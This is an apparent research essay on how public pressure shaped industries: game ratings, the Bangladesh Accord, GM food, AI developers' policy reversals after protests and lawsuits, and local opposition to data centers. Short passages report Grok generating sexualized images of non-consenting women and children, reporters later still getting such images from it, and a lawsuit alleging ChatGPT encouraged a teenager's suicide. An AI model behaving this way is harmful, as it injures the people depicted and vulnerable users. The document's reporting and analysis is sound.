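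The console makers' trade association set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which began work on 1 September 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994) reports that a publisher paid $500 and sent in recordings, scripts or other material showing its game's most extreme content, and three trained reviewers recommended one of five age groups. The reviewers didn't play the game, so they depended on the publisher's honesty, and a publisher that hid something risked a fine or a ban on selling the game.

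Companies that made games for personal computers couldn't agree with the console makers and launched a separate system based on questionnaires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's Help for Baffled Nintendo Parents* (1994). Even a credible threat of federal regulation did not produce a single standard. But ratings cost publishers little, since a popular new game sold for about $60 and they could keep making violent games as long as they labeled them.

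A label doesn't stop a 13-year-old from buying a game unless the shop asks for proof of age, and in 1994 a Wal-Mart official called such checks "cumbersome". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested shops and theaters by sending in 13- to 16-year-olds without a parent. The FTC's *Results of Nationwide Undercover Survey Released* (2003) and a later FTC release give the share who managed to buy:

| Survey | Games rated for ages 17 and over | Music with a warning label | Tickets to R-rated films |
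|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 85% | 46% |
| 2001 | 78% | 90% | 48% |
| 2003 | 69% | 83% | 36% |
| 2010 | 13% | 64% | about 33% |
| 2012 | 13% | 47% | 24% |

Game shops took about 15 years to enforce the ratings well. The first survey embarrassed them, and the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey* admits that retailers "were not doing a very good job". The share of teenagers who could buy the games fell to 42% in the FTC's 2006 survey and to 20% by 2009. The agency's report to Congress (FTC (2009)) also named the chains. Toys R Us sold to 44% of the young shoppers, while GameStop and Target turned away about nine in ten, so each chain had its own record to defend. Most of the large chains also belonged to an ESRB council that sent in undercover shoppers twice a year.

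The label alone can't explain this improvement, because music had a warning label too, and shops were still selling labelled music to most teenagers in 2010. The figures probably overstate the game shops' improvement a little, because the 2012 survey covered only national and regional chains, and in 2006 regional or local sellers had sold to 63% of the shoppers, compared with 35% at national ones. A California law may also have helped. The state banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, which gave retailers a reason to prove the ban unnecessary until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2011. But they did just as well in 2012, after the ruling.

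Having a game removed from shops can cost a publisher far more than a fine. After players found hidden sex scenes in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the publisher, Take-Two, recalled the game at a cost of about $24.5 million, according to GameSpot's *FTC Hot Coffee ruling scalds, but doesn't burn Take-Two*. The ESRB's maximum fine is $1 million, and the FTC didn't fine Take-Two. The rating system is weaker where shops don't require a rating. According to Game Developer, small studios can skip the ESRB if they sell through an online store such as Steam, which doesn't require one.

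### The Bangladesh Accord: a contract that unions could enforce

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several clothing factories. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but thousands of garment workers went back in the next day. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) note in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* that auditors had checked two of the factories shortly before the collapse.

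The Western brands that bought from these factories didn't own them and had no legal duty to the workers, and the Bangladeshi government rarely enforced its own safety rules. But campaigners could embarrass the brands in front of their customers. The Clean Clothes Campaign told shoppers which brands had used Rana Plaza, and North American students pressed their universities to write the new safety agreement into the licenses for university clothing. *After Rana Plaza* (Reinecke and Donaghey, 2015) argues that consumer campaigners and unions needed each other, because the campaigners could threaten a brand's image and the unions held out for a binding agreement instead of superficial changes.

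Most of the agreement already existed. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) describes how PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo signed an earlier version in 2012. That version would take effect only if at least four major buyers signed, much like the conditional pledge in the five-firm example. No third buyer signed, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 100 workers in November 2012. Gap had helped draft the text but chose to run its own inspections instead.

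After Rana Plaza, the unions gave companies until 15 May to sign. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, agreed on 13 May, and almost forty others followed within days. The demand had barely changed since 2012, so the disaster must have been the main reason companies signed, though H&M's lead and the deadline probably helped. It is harder to separate the effect of public anger from that of the brands' own shock. The campaigners who wrote this history also took part in it and may overrate their own influence.

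The companies did win some concessions. The earlier version asked a brand that dropped an unsafe factory to move its orders to another factory in Bangladesh if possible. The unions gave this up in return for a program lasting five years instead of two.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) worked in several steps:

1. Each brand listed its suppliers, and an independent inspector, whom neither brands nor unions nor factories could employ, had two years to examine them all.
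2. The inspector sent each report to the factory, the workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and published it within six.
3. The brands had to make the factory carry out repairs on a fixed timetable, and to agree prices or find other funding that made the repairs affordable.
4. If a factory still refused after warnings, the brands had to stop buying from it.

Publication mattered because a brand that found a dangerous factory could previously leave quietly. Some brands claimed that they had found dangers at the Garib & Garib factory and left before a fire killed 21 workers there in 2010, but they hadn't warned other buyers or the authorities. Each brand also paid toward the program in proportion to its purchases, up to $500,000 a year.

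Unions and companies had an equal number of seats on the committee in charge, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. If a union accused a brand of breaking its commitments, the committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country. This avoided Bangladesh's legal system, where contracts were hard to enforce and judges were not independent, as the London barristers of Essex Court Chambers (2018) explained in a lecture.

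In 2016, three years after the disaster, unions used the arbitration clause against two brands. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they could hear both cases, and both brands settled within about four months. One brand, accused of failing to make its suppliers fix hazards in time, agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund, according to IndustriALL, one of the unions that brought the case. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret, so customers never learned which brands were involved. The unions could therefore enforce the contract without having to arouse public anger again.

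The inspectors examined 1,106 factories and found about 80,000 hazards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*. Two years into the program, factories had fixed only about 20% of the problems, as the Ethical Trading Initiative reported, and inspectors had verified just over 2,500 of the repairs. After a local body took over the inspections, The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, found that more than 70 factories had still not made half of the required repairs. Unions blamed the new body's lack of binding powers, while the body mostly blamed the pandemic.

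The arrangement has lasted well beyond its original five years. In September 2026 its successor, the International Accord, had 300 member brands, which bought from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. But Reinecke and Donaghey (2023), in *What can we make of transnational industrial democracy*, question whether the approach can succeed where there has been no disaster.

Other companies, mostly North American ones such as Gap and Walmart, preferred a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories, but companies ran it and unions did not have an equal share of control. The two schemes together inspected about 1,700 factories, and the Alliance was much the smaller of the two. Donaghey and Reinecke conclude that a company-led scheme like the Alliance can solve problems effectively in the short run, but that lasting protection requires workers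 to share in running the scheme. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports wide agreement that workers covered by either scheme were safer than before, although many were still afraid to report problems.

A binding contract with unions may therefore not have been necessary to get fire doors fitted. But the Alliance operated beside a stricter competitor, the Bangladesh Accord, and campaigners could compare the two. Nobody knows how hard the Alliance would have pushed its suppliers without the Accord.

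### Genetically modified food: withdrawal without a code

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, for example to resist pests. Food made from them met little opposition when it first reached British shops. In the 1990s Sainsbury's and Safeway sold GM tomato purée with a conspicuous label and explanatory leaflets, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. It sat on the same shelf as ordinary purée and cost about 18% less by weight. By the time the stock ran out, opposition had grown, and the shops didn't order more.

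People worried about the effects of GM food on their health and the environment. Halweil also points to lingering distrust of food safety measures after mad-cow disease. He reports that opposition surged in February 1999, when an international group of scientists backed earlier research suggesting a health risk. Shoppers could easily punish a supermarket by switching to another. Supermarkets could then punish food manufacturers, who could stop buying GM soy and maize.

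The frozen-food chain Iceland was early to guarantee that its own products contained no GM ingredients. In March 1999, its managers told MPs that officials had called the policy harmful to the national interest and had predicted that Iceland wouldn't find enough non-GM crops, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British* (1999). By May, seven European chains had announced they would stop selling GM food, as the NZ Herald later recounted. Nestlé and Unilever, two of the world's three largest food companies, agreed to phase out GM food in Britain.

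A supermarket chain that dropped GM ingredients kept most of the benefit even if its rivals did nothing, because its own customers could see the change. Each withdrawal also left the remaining sellers more exposed. Laboratory tests made promises easy to check. Competition pushed several British retailers well beyond what the law was likely to require. The European Commission planned to let food contain up to 1% GM material without a label, but these retailers adopted much lower limits, usually 0.1%, according to Tickell (1999).

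Governments responded too. Austria banned GM maize against the wishes of the European Commission, and an Austrian member of the European Parliament said public hostility had left the government little choice, European Sources Online reported. From mid-1998 the European Union approved no new GM foods because national governments didn't agree to new approvals, though no law declared a halt. They still couldn't agree in May 2004, when the Commission ended the deadlock by approving a pest-resistant sweet corn (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). The United States challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, and its trade office, USTR, argued that the technology had a proven safety record.

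An industry code promising careful use of GM ingredients would not have satisfied the many shoppers who wanted none. Campaigners didn't trust promises either. The Irish Times' *Marks & Spencer says No to GM food* reports that an Irish group, Genetic Concern, rejected a voluntary pause and asked for a compulsory five-year one.

The supermarkets also had little to lose, because they hadn't developed the technology and could buy ordinary soy and maize instead. Seed companies such as Monsanto had far more at stake, but they couldn't make supermarkets stock their products. And because GM crops needed official approval, opponents in government only had to withhold it, which was much easier than agreeing on what a safe GM crop would look like.

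American corn exports to the European Union reportedly fell by 96% in a year. Pressure from shoppers doesn't explain the whole drop, because the European Union had approved only some GM strains. Reuters (1999) reported that importers were avoiding American crops in case they contained GM material, at a time when approvals had also stopped. The withdrawal also didn't settle whether the food was dangerous. A supermarket could protect its sales without knowing, so the same pressure could have removed a harmless product as easily as a harmful one.

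### What decided the outcome

Public pressure worked best when people asked for something that outsiders could check. Anyone can see whether a game carries a rating, and a laboratory can test food for modified genes. The public's demand for more regulation of AI is much less definite.

Somebody also has to refuse to deal with companies that don't comply. Wal-Mart, H&M and Sainsbury's could each do this more effectively than millions of scattered customers. AI has no obvious equivalent to these retailers, since most people can open a chatbot on its maker's website, much as players can buy an unrated game on Steam. Large business customers and government departments are better placed than individual users, because they could buy only from developers that accept outside testing. They would be checking a supplier, as H&M did. Under a pact among AI developers, the developers would have to accept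 inspection of their own work, which the clothing brands never had to do.

The costs were small as well. Publishers paid $500 a game, clothing brands had to contribute at most $500,000 a year to the inspection program, and supermarkets changed some ingredients. No company had to hold back its main product while a rival moved ahead. Outside testing of AI models might be similarly affordable, but a long pause in development would cost far more than anything these industries accepted. A withdrawal like that of GM food also seems unlikely, since shoppers lost far less by rejecting GM purée than regular users would lose by giving up chatbots.

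Selection bias probably makes public pressure look more effective in these histories than it is, because they come from industries that responded. Suppose that 50 industries have faced serious public anger and 20 of them sold through a retailer able to enforce rules. Five of those 20 reformed, and none of the other 30 did. Anyone who studied only the five reformers would find a powerful retailer every time and might conclude that having one is enough to bring reform, when only a quarter of the industries with one reformed. Industries that waited for the anger to pass are also harder to study, because they left no rating board or contract behind.

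Comparisons within a single history suffer less from this problem and are less encouraging. No new company signed the Bangladesh safety agreement after the Tazreen fire, and record shops were much slower than game shops to enforce their warning label.

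## Has public pressure changed what individual AI developers do?

Since 2018, AI companies have given up a military contract, stopped selling facial recognition to the police, restricted teenagers' use of chatbots and rewritten a deal with the Pentagon, each time amid public anger. But the anger was seldom the only pressure on them, as employees, judges and regulators often pushed in the same direction. Most of the changes required little sacrifice from the companies, and some did not last.

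### Google's pledge not to build weapons

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon program to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

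Employees were mostly responsible for Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's Project Maven. Few people outside Google had heard of the project before the employees protested, and customers did not stop using Google's search engine. The contract was also small compared with what Google stood to lose if AI researchers refused to work there. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

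In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. By then Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and had become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it had fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News.

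The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Each had written its own ban, so each could drop it without breaking a promise to the others.

### Three companies and police facial recognition

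In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three large technology companies limited police use of facial recognition. IBM announced on 8 June that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

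The protests explain the timing, but they were not specifically about software. Researchers and civil rights groups had already spent two years building the case against the software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. Amazon had dismissed similar findings about Rekognition and kept selling it, but the protests made those findings much harder to dismiss.

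IBM's announcement probably also made it harder for the other two companies to stay silent, much as each supermarket that dropped genetically modified food left the remaining sellers more exposed to public pressure. There is no sign that the three companies agreed on anything, and their limits differed in length and scope.

None of the three companies gave up much business. IBM earned little from facial recognition, and Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments. Amazon had a few police customers, but they were a tiny part of its business. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC kept selling, so police departments could still buy the technology.

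The limits lasted longer than the protests. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2023, however, IBM signed a contract to build a biometrics system for the British government that included facial matching. IBM argued that this was not the general-purpose facial recognition it had abandoned. Amazon and Microsoft had both called for a national law, but Congress did not pass one in the years that followed.

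### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Character.AI let teenagers hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which play fictional characters and companions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after months of talking to one of its chatbots. The company announced new safety features on the day the suit became public, and added a separate model for teenagers that December. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case, making a jury trial more likely.

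Stronger limits came after more families sued and governments became involved. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The next day Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

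OpenAI moved faster. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released on 29 September. Parents could link their account to their child's, block access at certain hours and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, so that it could apply its teenage settings to people who had not given their age.

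The Raine lawsuit coincided with the surge in searches for "AI regulation" that Trippenbach and colleagues found. Reporters learned many of the details of the deaths from court filings, so the effects of the courts and of publicity can't be separated. But the courts probably mattered more. People had been warning about chatbots and children for years, but OpenAI promised parental controls seven days after the lawsuit, which could make it pay damages and expose its internal messages.

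These protections went further than the limits on facial recognition because, after companies had adopted them separately, at least one state made some of them compulsory for all companies. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers chatbots' interactions with users but doesn't require safety tests on the underlying model.

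### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok often generated the images and posted them publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days.

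Public outrage alone drew a weak response from X. On 9 January 2026, it limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, a move the British government called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, the British media regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Later that day, X said it had stopped all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

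Governments got the change within a week, after two weeks of complaints from users had failed to. The regulators were themselves responding to public anger, so the public deserves some of the credit. But Musk had dismissed British threats as an excuse for censorship. A company whose owner enjoys defying critics is hard to embarrass into changing, though it is less able to ignore a ban on its product.

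The fix was incomplete. In the weeks that followed, reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualized images of people who had not consented. xAI also didn't become more careful in general. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's summer index and received a failing grade, though the scandal itself may have contributed to both.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The best test of customers' power came in early 2026, when they had a company to blame and a well-known alternative to switch to. Anthropic had been negotiating with the Pentagon over military use of Claude and wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon said it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with it. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own agreement the same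 day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, put the value of the contract at up to $200 million.

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract let the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes". The contract text quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and referred to existing law for most of the detail. Critics thought this looked like the deal Anthropic had refused.

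Users reacted within a day. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store, up from 124th a month earlier.

These percentages have low baselines, because few people delete or review an app on a normal day. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. Visits to its American website were down more, by 17% from the week before. The organizers of the boycott, called QuitGPT, claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken action. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, that figure included people who had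 only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website.

On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced changes to the contract. Under the new text, OpenAI's system could not be "intentionally used" to spy on Americans in the United States. The new text also covered personal data bought from commercial brokers. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the old text had mentioned only private information, which would have left purchased location data and browsing records available. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

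This was a real but limited improvement. One clause uses the word "intentionally" and another "deliberate", so they may not protect Americans whose data the software collects while looking for something else. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled explanations had only raised more doubts about how much the company would do for the government. Altman announced no change to the terms on autonomous weapons, the other main subject of Anthropic's dispute.

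Public anger very probably caused the new wording. Altman reopened a three-day-old deal and admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But he had to worry about employees as well as customers. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter, Townhall reported, and Altman's admission first appeared in a message to staff. Three days was too short for cancelled subscriptions to do much financial damage, so Altman was reacting to what customers and employees might do next. The Pentagon could easily agree to the new wording. One of its officials told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

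ChatGPT's usage hardly suffered in the longer run. *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (Varghese, 2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that the app passed one billion monthly users in May, up 62% from a year earlier. Claude had 56 million. Americans who installed Claude in the first quarter were spending only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, so most of them seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

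Some figures look worse for OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports increases of 132% in April and 413% in March, but part of both increases must come from ChatGPT having many more users who could uninstall it. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the visits chatbots send to other websites fell from above 84% to 76.85% in the year to April. Much of the loss went to Google's Gemini, which Google was building into its phones, browser and search engine.

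Claude kept some of its gains. Its share of those visits rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, then slipped to 2.66% in April. Anthropic had therefore won customers by setting itself apart from a rival, but this did not persuade other companies to copy it. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Anthropic was not among them because of the dispute over safety restrictions, DW reported.

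### The campaign against Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic itself became the target in November. On the 18th, a day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, saying the company warns that AI systems that build better AI systems could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its interests.

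In its announcement, the Center cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that the company writes for itself, as an example. Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped those commitments in February, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks runs the Center. The signatories included Nobel laureates, safety researchers, and accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible.

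The list was impressive, but its breadth was also a weakness. People who want a pause and people who want no restrictions can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical, but not on what it should do instead. The statement asked the public to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, but named no rule or test that Anthropic could adopt to satisfy its critics. By contrast, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing demanded a specific measure, a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

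Investors still bought the shares, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock listing on record, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later fell closer to $1 trillion. The statement probably didn't cause the fall, because investors could read it before they bought.

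Anthropic answered its critics only in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. At the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in training the company's next model. The statement may have influenced this decision, but Amodei had already argued for slower development in September, and he said no incident had prompted the delay.

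The campaign could still hurt Anthropic by making it harder to recruit. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, which now includes some of the company's harshest critics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke at the protest. But employees who stay stand to lose a lot if the share price falls. NPR put the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita warned that founders and employees could unite against the trust meant to protect the company's mission.

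### Evidence that developers ignore public opinion

Developers seem to pay little attention to public dislike unless it comes with a lawsuit, a scandal or a protest. In April 2026, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* argued that growing skepticism had not changed what their chief executives said in public. Amodei had again warned of a "serious employment crisis" just after unveiling a powerful new model. Altman complained about rivals' "fear-based marketing", but most developers kept telling people to use AI or fall behind.

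This evidence concerns public relations more than conduct. A company can ignore public opinion in its speeches and still test its models carefully, and honest warnings about jobs may be better than cheerful advertisements. Anthropic's record stock market listing gave developers little reason to regret their indifference, though Axios had also suggested seven months earlier that they might once they had shareholders to please.

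Changes to safety pledges are more telling, since developers weakened several of them while public concern was high. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this trend in July, drawing on the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic, so neither is a neutral judge. But the companies' military contracts and Anthropic's February change are publicly documented.

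Research inside companies is more hopeful, though it mostly covers ordinary AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI, published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never tested whether their systems treated groups of people unfairly. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or following the lead of one determined colleague. Some were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

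Studies published since 2023 found more regular testing, more specialist staff and better record-keeping. Public scandals may have helped start this work, but law and company policy did more to make it routine. European developers were more aware of these issues than others and often credited this to European Union rules, especially on privacy. Americans and Britons more often mentioned company policies and public debate. Privacy, which strict laws already covered, ranked first in all four surveys that compared developers' priorities.

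Legal duties didn't guarantee serious fairness work either. In finance, hiring and health care, where discrimination laws already apply, companies often listed fairness tests as a requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do them. Deng and colleagues recommend that governments use the prospect of future rules to make companies build expertise in advance, which is another form of regulatory threat.

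The review can't establish what caused the improvement. Most of the studies relied on interviews, in which people may exaggerate their employer's good intentions, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft Research. Companies may also accept fairness tests on hiring tools without being any more willing to delay a frontier model, which costs far more.

### Did any developers move together?

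| Case | Main source of pressure | Result | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and weapons, 2018 | Employees | Pledge, withdrawn in 2025 | Solo action |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Public protest, researchers | Three companies' limits, of different strength | Parallel action |
| Teenagers and chatbots, 2024–2026 | Courts, then regulators | Age limits and parental controls | Parallel action, then a legal duty in California |
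| Grok's images, 2026 | Regulators | Partial block | Solo action |
| ChatGPT and the Pentagon, 2026 | Customers and employees | Stricter wording on surveillance | Solo action |
| Anthropic's listing, 2026 | Experts and activists | No clear change | None |

Public pressure did not lead rival developers to make a joint promise or accept a common inspector in any of these cases. Only the protection of teenagers went beyond parallel action, and that required a legislature to act. Courts and regulators also secured the most substantial changes, although public anger helped get them involved.

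Employees came closest to asking for an agreement between rivals. In an open letter during the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI and Google staff urged the leaders of both companies to jointly refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Several developers said they held similar principles. If they had all refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept limits or do without the leading models. But each developer could win a contract by agreeing while another refused, and xAI also had a deal for classified work.

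OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, which could have produced a common standard written into contracts. But once OpenAI had signed, it had little power to insist. Large buyers in the video-game and clothing industries had forced their suppliers to accept stricter rules, whereas the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and could replace a supplier that refused.

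## What have voters and opponents of data centers won from the industry?

A developer can train a new model without asking the public, but to build a data center it needs local officials to approve the use of the land and issue permits, and a utility to connect the site to the grid. Each of these steps gives opponents a chance to stop the project. Opponents of data centers have won more from the AI industry than any other part of the backlash has, though very little of what they have won concerns the safety of AI models.

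### Why opponents chose data centers

In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed having a data center built in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* cites these figures and attributes the opponents' success partly to how easy it is to delay construction in an American town, even for people who can't sway their member of Congress. Neighbors also have real grievances, such as constant low-frequency noise and tax breaks that leave less money for public services, although complaints about water use have often been exaggerated, according to Platformer.

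Olson's theory of collective action helps explain why this opposition is so well organized. The neighbors of a proposed data center are a small group, each has a lot to lose, and a few dozen of them can fill a council meeting. The number of opposition groups doubled to 833 in early 2026, across 49 states.

Companies made things worse for themselves by being secretive. They often used code names and asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents might first hear of a project when it appeared on a council's agenda, according to *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026).

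Some of the anger is about AI in general. Mills reported that the pollster Brent Buchanan told the *Newsweek* webinar that people in focus groups had called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When moderators explained that data centers also support services such as Netflix, participants replied that those already seemed to be working fine. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may well get a vote on whether a data center is built, even though they have none on the next model.

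### How many projects they have stopped

The available counts differ a lot because they measure different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its figures for the first half of the year are in its own *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that opposition has stopped (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the highest estimate of cancellations, based on public records, local media and a survey of officials.

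| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July–September | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
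| Heatmap News | Year to early October | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks its own total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost. Relae's count is more useful for seeing how projects end. Local governments formally rejected seven of its 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Opponents stopped only seven projects in the same quarter of 2025.

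The canceled projects would have spread their spending over several years, and a company that one town turns away can try another. So the cancellations do not mean that opponents have stopped a third of the more than $800 billion that technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year.

Developers can't avoid a statewide moratorium as easily as a local one by moving a project elsewhere. New York has a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) cites it as part of a trend toward restricting data centers before anyone proposes one. Texas matters more, because the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to provide 41% of new American capacity in 2028. Its newly elected governor, Gina Hinojosa, promised to keep a moratorium there until the legislature deals with the effects on water, electricity, air and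 property rights. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2028 could face delays, although most analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

A serious shortage of computing power would slow all the frontier developers at once, which none of them could arrange alone. But it would be a crude way to pace development, because it would favor companies that already have large data centers and wouldn't require anyone to spend the extra time on safety.

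### The ballot measures of 3 November

Voters backed the side opposed to data centers in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November, by the count of the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks the results down. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them:

- five full bans and 12 partial ones, some of which cover only large data centers
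- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two measures that require voters to approve certain large developments
- two sets of zoning rules
- one demand for financial guarantees from developers that want tax incentives
- two statements of opposition with no legal force

Voters also rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, seven of which were nonbinding. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. Six local votes earlier in the year also went against data centers.

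*Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) put the average vote for restrictions at 75%, using a slightly different tally of 43 wins and one loss. Party made little difference, at least in Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily's comparison of the places that passed restrictions.

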